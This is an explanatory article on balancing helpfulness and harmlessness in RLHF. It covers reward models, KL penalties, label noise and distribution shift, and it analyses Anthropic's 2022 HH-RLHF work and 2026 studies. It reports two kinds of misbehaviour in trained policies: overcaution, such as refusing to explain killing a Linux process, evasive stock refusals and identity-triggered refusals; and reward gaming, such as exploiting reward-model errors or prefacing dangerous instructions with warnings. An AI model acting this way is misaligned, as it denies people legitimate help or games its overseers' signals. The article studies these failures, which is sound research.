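# Balancing Helpfulness and Harmlessness When Reward Signals Shift or Are Noisy

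## The two goals and the ways their scores go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through a stage of training in which developers try to make them both helpful and harmless. A helpful model does what the user needs, and a harmless one avoids causing damage or giving others the means to cause it. These goals don't conflict for most requests, such as one for a pasta recipe. For some requests, however, a more helpful response is also riskier, and developers have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of helpfulness. That decision is hard to carry out because nobody can check millions of training responses by hand, so developers use scores from other models, which make mistakes.

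In its published guidance for its model Claude, Anthropic discusses a request of this kind, in which someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The information could help a person make something toxic, but it also helps people avoid poisoning themselves while cleaning. A full answer would name the combinations, the gas each gives off and the amounts that do harm. A partial answer would list the products to keep apart and explain what to do after an accident, without giving amounts. The model could also refuse.

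A rater scoring helpfulness ranks a full answer highest and a refusal lowest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses a four-point scale: 1 for a hard refusal, 2 for general safety education, 3 for a partial answer and 4 for a detailed full answer. The scale applies only to responses that have passed a separate safety check. A rater looking for material that somebody could misuse will rank the same answers in the opposite order. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, illustrates the conflict with a harsher case, in which a user wants help harming another person and maximal helpfulness would mean going along. Anthropic's researchers had already met this conflict in 2022, in an early assistant they trained to be both helpful and harmless.

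The harmlessness ranking is less certain than it looks. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A user who asks the chemicals question and gets no answer may go on to mix bleach with ammonia, so a rater who counts that accident might well rank the partial answer first.

### From preferences to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for turning such rankings into behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. As of 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Programs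 mostly can't check helpfulness and harmlessness this way, so learned scores still matter for both.

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* because it is effectively a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

Raters, who may be people or other AI models, look at two responses to one prompt and mark the better one. The two responses and the label make a *preference pair*. The *reward model* is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, its score for a response. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these scores with the raters' choices:

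$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The loss for one pair, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of that probability. When one response scores three points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and about 3 if the rater chose the other, roughly sixty times as much. So a wrong label on a clear-cut pair has a large effect on the scores.

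This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. The preferences therefore don't determine what a score of zero means. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but it is a problem for setting a fixed limit on harm.

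Developers can run the same procedure but ask raters which response is more harmful. This produces a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy which maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

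$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference would almost never give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score.

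*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here because it implies that the score is reliable only for such outputs.

The penalty does not correct errors, however. For a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution, the objective has an exact solution:

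$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response's score is too high by $\delta$, that response ends up $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. With $\beta = 0.5$, an error of one point multiplies the odds by about seven.

### Ways to hold two goals at once

The objective above takes only one score, but the developer now has two. Suppose the developer is choosing among five policies with the following average scores, on invented scales from 0 to 10.

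| Policy | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A: answers everything in full | 9 | 9 |
| B: gives partial answers to risky requests | 8 | 4 |
| C: as B, but refuses many borderline requests | 5 | 3 |
| D: refuses anything near a risk | 2 | 1 |
| E: refuses many ordinary requests and answers some risky ones | 4 | 5 |

E is never the best choice, since B is both more helpful and less harmful. The other four form the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which one goal can improve only if the other gets worse. Going from A to B gives up one point of helpfulness and removes five points of harm, which looks like a good trade. Going from B to D gives up six points of helpfulness and removes three of harm. Which of the four is best depends on what the developer values.

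The simplest method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weight 1 on helpfulness and a weight $w$ on harm, the combined reward is helpfulness minus $w$ times harm. In the table, A wins when $w$ is below 0.2, B wins between 0.2 and 2, and D wins above 2. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 1.9 therefore does not change the winner, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 loses six points of helpfulness. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise the usual routine of guessing weights, training, looking at the behaviour and guessing again. They call it semi-blind, since engineers see only the outcomes of the weights they try. It also leaves engineers making trade-offs that other people should make.

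The weight also has meaning only relative to the scales of the two scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes rescaling a single reward to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep its scale consistent across training. In a sum of two scores, a change in the scale of either one changes the balance between them.

C never gets the best weighted score, whatever the weight. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains that weighted sums cannot reach the best points on non-convex parts of the trade-off surface, where the front sags inward, as it does between B and D. How much this matters is debatable, because a model that behaved like B half the time and like D the other half would average 5 on helpfulness and 2.5 on harm, which beats C. A developer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing, but one who minds the model answering a question at one time and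 refusing it at another has a reason to want C.

With a *limit*, the developer instead asks for as much helpfulness as possible while average harm stays at or below some value. A limit of 3 selects C from these five policies. Training often enforces the limit through a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it. A limit on an average still allows some very bad responses if enough mild ones offset them. Anthropic's guidance sets stricter limits, called hard constraints, on what Claude may do for a short list of extreme harms, such as serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and no benefit to the user justifies crossing them.

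The remaining option is to let the user choose the weights. With weighted sums alone, a developer has to train a separate model for every weighting, which soon becomes too expensive. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train one model on many weightings and write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the reward for each response is the weighted sum under the weights in its own prompt. This suits preferences that differ between people or change over time. It is less suitable for preventing harm, because the person asking for something dangerous would also choose how much weight harmlessness gets.

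### Where the errors come from

Each of these methods balances scores, and no score is exact. The *reward error* is the gap between a reward or cost model's score and the true value it is meant to estimate.

One cause is *label noise*, which occurs when preference labels don't match the rater's own careful judgment or the intended standard. A rater who knows no chemistry might compare two answers about cleaning products and pick the one that wrongly calls a mixture harmless as the safer answer. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace noisy data to differences in expertise among raters, and add that raters and researchers may prefer different things. The Bradley-Terry model can account for some of this noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the model can describe an unreliable labeller, and when one response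 scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that the lower-scoring response will be chosen 27% of the time. In its standard form, it doesn't account for a careless rater who errs as often on clear pairs as on close ones, or for a group of raters who all share a mistake.

Perfect labels would not prevent *policy-induced shift*, in which the policy's responses change during training until they no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. Suppose that, in the original data, responses with a safety warning were usually the less harmful ones. The cost model learns to give text with warnings a low harm score. The policy then learns to open with a warning and follow it with complete instructions for something dangerous, a combination rare in the data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains that machine learning models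 typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they trained on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that optimisation pushes the policy towards just those regions where the reward model is inaccurate.

The usual symptom is *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the learned score after true quality has stopped rising. Because the score alone doesn't reveal this, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also testing the policy with measures independent of the reward model that trained it.

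*Deployment shift* happens after release, when the prompts, uses or safety standards differ from those in training, and it can happen even if the policy has not changed. OpenAI's rules on questions about crime, for example, have changed. Under the earlier rules, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, a model refused any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer rules allow it to answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of commonly known methods. A cost model that learned the earlier rules would still mark that overview as a violation. Prompts can also shift while the rules stay the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) treat unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses as separate problems for a reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*.

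An error in one score is enough to alter the balance, because training depends on how the two compare. Suppose the helpfulness scores are exact but the harm labels are noisy. If careful raters would agree 95% of the time on which of two responses is more harmful, and one label in five then flips at random, agreement in the data falls to 77%. The gap in harm scores that best fits the data shrinks from about 2.9 points to 1.2. The cost model may still rank every pair correctly, but it understates how much more harmful the worse response is.

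With a weight of 3 on harm, the correct scores in the table select policy D. If the cost model scores every policy at half its true harm, the same weight and helpfulness scores select B, and actual harm rises from 1 to 4. The harm limit of 3 fails to exclude B, because the model scores its harm as 2. A user who asked for 80% harmlessness would also get a different mixture, because the percentages multiply the wrong scores.

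A constant error in the harm scores affects the methods differently. If every harm score is one point too low, the weighted sum still picks the same policy, since all the options gain equally. But the limit now allows B, because its true harm of 4 is scored as 3. Anyone who sets a limit therefore has to define the zero point of the harm scores, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined.

Errors can also make a model too cautious. Lambert recounts a well-known case from 2023 in which a chat model declined to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process and lectured the user on harming living beings. This is *over-refusal*, declining requests that the model could have answered safely. A cost model that assigned a high harm score to the word "kill" could cause it even if the helpfulness score were flawless, because a large enough false harm score outweighs any benefit. Lambert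 blames training methods only in part, and also points to the developers' guidelines for the data and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives.

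## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: one reward model for both goals

In April 2022, Anthropic described its early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted the assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and used one reward model for both goals. Each response got a single score, with no separate harm score to weight or limit. The balance between the goals depended on which human comparisons the reward model was trained on and which prompts the policy was trained on.

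### How the team collected the comparisons

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the model produced two responses, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from it. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (*red-teaming*) and picked the more harmful response. The reward model learned to score the less harmful response higher.

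The data came in three batches, as the team's models improved.

| Batch | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

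Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons therefore use responses from the weakest system in the project. Anthropic released its comparisons as the HH-RLHF dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models by late 2024.

The labels were noisy. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing without checking their labels against a standard. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was harder than average. It's hard to say how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, because people without a shared definition of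 harm can disagree even after careful thought.

### Mixing the two sets

The team trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets to measure how strongly the goals conflict. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of harmlessness data went from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The team tested each one on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

A reward model trained on one goal alone did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about 50% of the time, so a result far below that means the model had learned preferences that conflict with the other goal. In the helpfulness data, the better response is usually the one that does what the user asked. A reward model that has learned only this preference will score a plan for a bank robbery above a refusal to help with one. The conflict is therefore present in the scores before any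 policy is trained on them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) re-examines this conflict.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could handle both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model in effect sorts requests into reasonable and harmful ones, then scores the response for helpfulness or harmlessness accordingly. Larger models may be better at this sorting. The accuracy figures are consistent with this idea but don't test it directly.

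The team also tried changing the weights instead of the data. When a reward model trains on both sets, its total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed number that the team chose before training from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which would change during training. It affects how the reward model learns, not how the policy's reward is put together. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the 52-billion-parameter model's by only 1.5%. Average accuracy over the two goals was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. This isn't surprising, because the base and rejection-sampling batches together hold 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a weight of about 2.2 gives the two sets equal influence.

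Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures only how well a reward model ranks responses like those it was trained on. The policy soon started writing other kinds of responses, and even the largest models had trouble balancing helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Too much harmlessness and too little help

Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, they recommended therapy or other professional help. This made the policies much less useful.

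The team looked for the cause in a 52-billion-parameter policy. At intervals during training, they had it answer held-out helpfulness and red-teaming prompts and recorded the reward model's scores separately for each set. They compared these with the scores of the responses in the human comparisons. The policy's average score on red-teaming prompts had climbed into the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its average on helpfulness prompts was still well within the normal range.

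Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably still under-optimised for helpfulness. Changing the length of training could not fix both problems. Stopping earlier would have left the policy less helpful, and training longer would have pushed the harmlessness scores further into the range where they mean little.

The policy learned harmlessness faster than helpfulness because harmlessness was easier to learn. To score very well on a red-teaming prompt, a policy probably only has to recognise that the request is harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that". A helpful response has to be correct and tailored to each prompt. Training also does little to discourage a policy from overusing a high-scoring stock reply when the reward model can't tell a sensitive question from a harmful one.

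The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, had almost no effect here. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of about 52%. The team thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

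### How the labelling rule caused it

Collecting more harmlessness data of the same kind would not have helped much, because if a flat refusal is the least harmful response, a policy that already refuses flatly has nothing left to learn. Bai and colleagues wanted instead an assistant that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator", but their labelling rule made it very difficult to train one.

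In an invented example, a worker asks the assistant how to get into a neighbour's house. One response lists ways to force a window, and the other is "I can't answer that." The worker picks the list because it is more harmful, and the conversation continues from that response. By the next turn the assistant is already helping with a burglary, so both new responses are likely to be bad. From pairs like these, the reward model learns that a flat refusal is better than a list of break-in methods. Few pairs compare a flat refusal with a thoughtful attempt to change the person's mind, so the data don't show the models what to do instead of giving harmful help.

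The rule of marking the more harmful response did damage by steering each conversation toward more harmful responses. It made no difference to the label on any single pair, since marking either response identifies both. The team had chosen the rule to explore fully how badly the models could behave. The opposite rule would have produced better examples, but its labels were noisier. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response, and they often made mistakes.

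The wording of the question probably contributed too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness because they were asked only about harm, and an evasive response does none. For new comparison tests, the team told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless responses. Workers following this instruction gave the assistant trained with the old comparisons worse harmlessness ratings in the later stages of its training. The team suspects that the assistant was becoming increasingly evasive, which the old reward model favoured but the new instruction penalised.

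The same paper replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model, which judged pairs of responses against 16 written principles. With these labels, the assistant was almost never evasive. When the team over-optimised it by training it for too long, however, it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to red-teaming prompts.

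An outside audit by Chehbouni and colleagues supports the diagnosis. They read about 4,200 of the responses the dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the problem and gave advice. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were marked as more harmless because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but good responses to harmful requests were clearly scarce.

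They also trained three small models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The models refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, after training on the full dataset, but almost none after training on the helpfulness part alone. Since this method uses no separate reward model, the over-refusal seems to come from the comparisons.

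Particular words caused some of the refusals of safe prompts. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, and a model can learn to treat such words as signs of harm. One of the three models refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American", but only 30% of those containing "young". When the auditors removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, that model's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. Another model improved less, and the third didn't improve at all.

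### Checking the scores with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues also wanted to know how far they could trust a rising reward model score. The most direct check is to ask people to compare versions of the policy from different points in training, but this is slow and expensive. They therefore split the base and rejection-sampling data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other to score the same responses.

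The scores have no fixed zero point, so the team first took each model's average score on a common set of held-out samples and subtracted it from that model's scores.

The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which indicates that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust.

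This check can miss errors that both reward models share, an important limitation that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge. Both models learned from the same workers under the same labelling rule, so both would probably have given a stock refusal a high score. The check can reveal errors that depend on how the comparisons happened to be split in half, but a policy that recommends therapy to everyone could pass it.

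For much of training in the same experiments, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The paper's explanation is that when the policy changes by a small amount, the score changes in proportion to that amount, while the divergence grows with its square. Doubling the gain in score therefore requires about four times the divergence. Developers can use this relationship to forecast roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given score, but not to determine whether the score is still accurate at that distance.

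### More helpfulness prompts and fresh comparisons

The quickest remedy for the overcautious policies was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This changed the balance without changing the reward model, and the authors say it partly solved the problem. However, they suspect that they used too many helpfulness prompts for the final assistant. During its training, they checked how often the policy itself gave a higher probability to the better response in a held-out pair, and this rate did not seem to improve on the harmlessness pairs.

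The other remedy dealt with policy-induced shift. The reward model was unreliable at high scores because it had seen few responses that good, so the team used its best policies to produce some:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to that policy and compare its responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones, train a new reward model on all of them, and train a new policy against it.

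The team repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy to workers at once.

The final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly in the base data, 70% in the rejection-sampling data and 67% in the online data. As responses improve, the differences between them get smaller and harder to judge, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the new data was bad. The researchers took the trend as a sign that they were collecting the kind of comparisons they had lacked.

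A better test was whether people liked the resulting policy more. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the online data had made the dataset about 20% larger and the team had improved its training settings in the meantime. Instead, the team trained two policies with identical settings, one using about 44,000 base comparisons and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

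However, both policies in that experiment were trained only for helpfulness, and the online batch contains no red-teaming comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons improve helpfulness, but it doesn't show that they would have fixed the harmlessness scores, which were the ones outside the range of the data. Fresh red-teaming comparisons collected under the old rule might have led to the same problem.

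Even with fresh data, the reward model's scores in the final round predicted a much larger improvement during training than crowdworkers reported. The team traced a significant part of this gap to a difference between the training and test conversations. In training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the team's own tests, workers wrote new messages and the policies being tested wrote all the assistant's responses.

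*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) suggests that repeated collection reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. In its four-round simulation, with a large reward model standing in for the human raters, over-optimisation shrank each round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, and restarting the policy from its original state each round was the robust choice. Anthropic's team had done both. The simulation used a policy of only 410 million parameters and a single goal, so it can't show whether two goals would improve at the same rate.

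### Flagging unusual prompts

A deployed assistant also receives prompts unlike those in its training data. Bai and colleagues tested a way to detect such prompts before the assistant answers, which could let a developer reject harmful requests without first collecting any examples of them.

The detector uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. The team took the activations of one layer for every helpfulness prompt, and calculated their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For a new prompt with activations $x$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

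$$d(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

The distance is large when $x$ differs from the average in ways that helpfulness prompts seldom do. The team got better results by subtracting a second distance, calculated as if the numbers in $x$ varied independently. The difference depends more on unusual combinations of values than on unusually large or small values.

They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random red-teaming prompt gets a higher score than a random helpfulness prompt. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Without any harmful examples, the best result was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the largest model. The team then trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate ten red-teaming prompts from the helpfulness prompts, which raised the AUROC to 0.94. With the same ten examples, the smallest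 model reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model, which is 4,000 times its size, reached without any.

These numbers probably overstate how well the detector works. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the two halves of the dataset share almost no topics: the helpfulness conversations are about things like cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teaming ones are about things like digital piracy and alcohol. A detector could do well by recognising the topic. After release, it might flag an honest question about dangerous cleaning products and pass a harmful request that looks like a recipe. New, harmless uses would also look unusual. That matters less for an assistant with one narrow job, such as a coding assistant that should ignore other subjects, and Anthropic's paper also suggests using the detector this way.

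### From 52 billion parameters to present-day models

Larger reward models handled both goals at once, worked with a wider range of mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and stayed reliable for longer during training. If that trend has continued, a current reward model should seldom confuse a harmful request with a merely sensitive one.

Extrapolating is risky, though, as the paper's results show. RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters worse at general language tests, but it made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better at tests without worked examples. Bai and colleagues point out that someone who had studied only the small models would have got the direction of the effect wrong for larger ones. A trend measured up to 52 billion parameters could also change in larger models, particularly since training methods have changed.

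Making the reward model larger also can't fix a bad labelling rule. A more capable model predicts the workers' choices more accurately, so if workers tend to choose flat refusals, it will score those refusals higher too.

Researchers were still using HH-RLHF in 2026. Lee and colleagues used it to test their method of writing the weights into the prompt. Some developers use the dataset without its labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, keeps about 76,000 of the 112,000 prompts it started with and discards the 2022 responses and preferences. The policy generates new responses, and a newer reward model scores them. Other methods, such as Safe RLHF, train separate models for the two goals instead of using a single score.

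Bai and colleagues studied average behaviour in their 2022 experiments and left the worst cases to later work, so their results provide little evidence about rare disasters in models of any size.

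## Why the goals conflict: two studies from 2026

Anthropic's 2022 mixing experiment showed that preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but not why combining them causes trouble. Two studies from 2026 give different explanations. One attributes the trouble to the reward model, where both goals depend on many of the same neurons. The other attributes it to the training prompts, many of which allow a high score on only one goal. A larger reward model, or a separate one for each goal, might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

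### One reward model, two sets of preferences

Eshaan Tanwar and Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen trained 54 reward models for *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, starting from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family. They trained helpful reward models on only the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, harmless ones on only the harmlessness comparisons, and mixed ones on both. They used three random seeds for each language model, which gave 18 reward models of each kind.

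They then tested the models on 25 sets of comparisons from public benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on five of those sets, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Helpful models | Harmless models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: safe requests that sound dangerous | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| XSTest: requests the model should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Dangerous requests the model should refuse | 0% | 96% | 42% |
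| AlpacaEval: ordinary instructions, hard set | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| LLMBar: the worse response answers a similar but different request | 23% | 74% | 21% |

The helpful models rank the answer above the refusal almost regardless of the request, and the harmless models do the reverse. Neither kind distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones, and each averages about 52% over the two XSTest rows. The mixed models average 75%, so training on both goals taught them something about this distinction that neither specialist had learned.

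Tanwar and Atanasova nevertheless conclude that mixing loses a lot. Their measure is *behavioural retention*, the share of comparisons ranked correctly by at least one of the two specialists that the mixed model also ranks correctly:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of comparisons that a model gets right. Retention averages 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests. It is high for ordinary instructions (0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval set) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but only 0.24 on the LLMBar test in the table, which is designed to catch reward models that overrate superficially helpful responses. The authors interpret this to mean that joint training preserves simple behaviours but not subtler ones. Refusing dangerous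 requests seems just as simple as refusing offensive ones, yet its retention is 0.43, which doesn't fit that interpretation well.

Retention is a harsh measure, though. If one specialist nearly always favours the refusal and the other nearly always favours the answer, at least one of them is right about almost every comparison between a refusal and an answer, so a mixed model would need near-perfect judgement to score 1. The LLMBar result also has a less worrying interpretation. The harmless models get 74% there but only 16% on AlpacaEval, so they probably give a low score to whichever response looks more helpful. This produces the correct choice when the test's designers have made the worse response look helpful, so a mixed model that stops doing it hasn't necessarily lost a skill.

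Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is better evidence that the goals interfere. With the smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters), the specialists reach 70–71% on their own goals and the mixed model reaches 64% on both together. With the largest (1.7 billion), the specialists reach 74–75% and the mixed model 73%, so the gap nearly disappears, much as Anthropic found with its larger reward models. The GPT-2 models don't show the same trend, and the largest of them loses about as much accuracy from mixing as the smallest SmolLM2 model.

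Even when a mixed model ranks two responses correctly, its scores are closer to zero than a specialist's. When the margin between scores is smaller, a smaller reward error can reverse the ranking. For example, a one-point error in the gap between two scores can reverse a half-point lead but not a two-point lead. How much this matters depends on whether the errors shrink along with the scores, which the study doesn't measure.

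### Neurons that both goals use

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons, the units that make up the network. For each reward model, they picked the 10% with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. They then set those activations to zero, a procedure called ablation, and repeated the tests.

The harmless models lost about 12 percentage points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpful models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. The authors infer that these neurons support one goal and hold back the other.

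The losses are good evidence that the neurons matter, especially since removing randomly chosen neurons did less damage. The gains are harder to interpret. After ablation, the harmless models' accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% for requests they should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33% for requests they should answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if ablation simply made the models' scores more random. The rise could therefore have happened even if none of the neurons worked against helpfulness.

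A second set of experiments addresses the conflict more directly. About half of the neurons that matter for either goal matter for both, compared with 30% when the researchers drew the same number from each layer at random. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models reduced performance by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal reduced it by about one point or less.

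Shared neurons might not cause conflict if they carried information useful for both goals, such as what the user is asking about. Tanwar and Atanasova checked this by *patching*, which means copying activations from one model into another while both read the same text. They copied the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model, first from a helpful model and then from a harmless one. They recorded +1 if accuracy on a test moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it moved in opposite directions.

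On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two specialists tend to use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests, there was little sign of conflict: the average was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

The largest reward model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. All the reward models were trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, whose bias towards flat refusals makes the goals look unusually opposed. Reward models trained on better examples might not use their shared neurons so differently. The study also trains no policy, so it can't show how much the conflict affects an assistant's behaviour.

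### Prompts that allow only one high score

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the conflict to the training prompts instead. They argue that a typical safety prompt contains a single harmful request, so a response can be safe or helpful but not both. A policy trained on such prompts learns to refuse, however the two goals are weighted.

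The study's main evidence is a test in which a model answered each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times. The prompts were harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary requests from another. A language model rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the classifier Llama Guard labelled it safe or unsafe. On the harmful requests, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more responses didn't raise the highest score. On the ordinary requests, the share of responses scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points.

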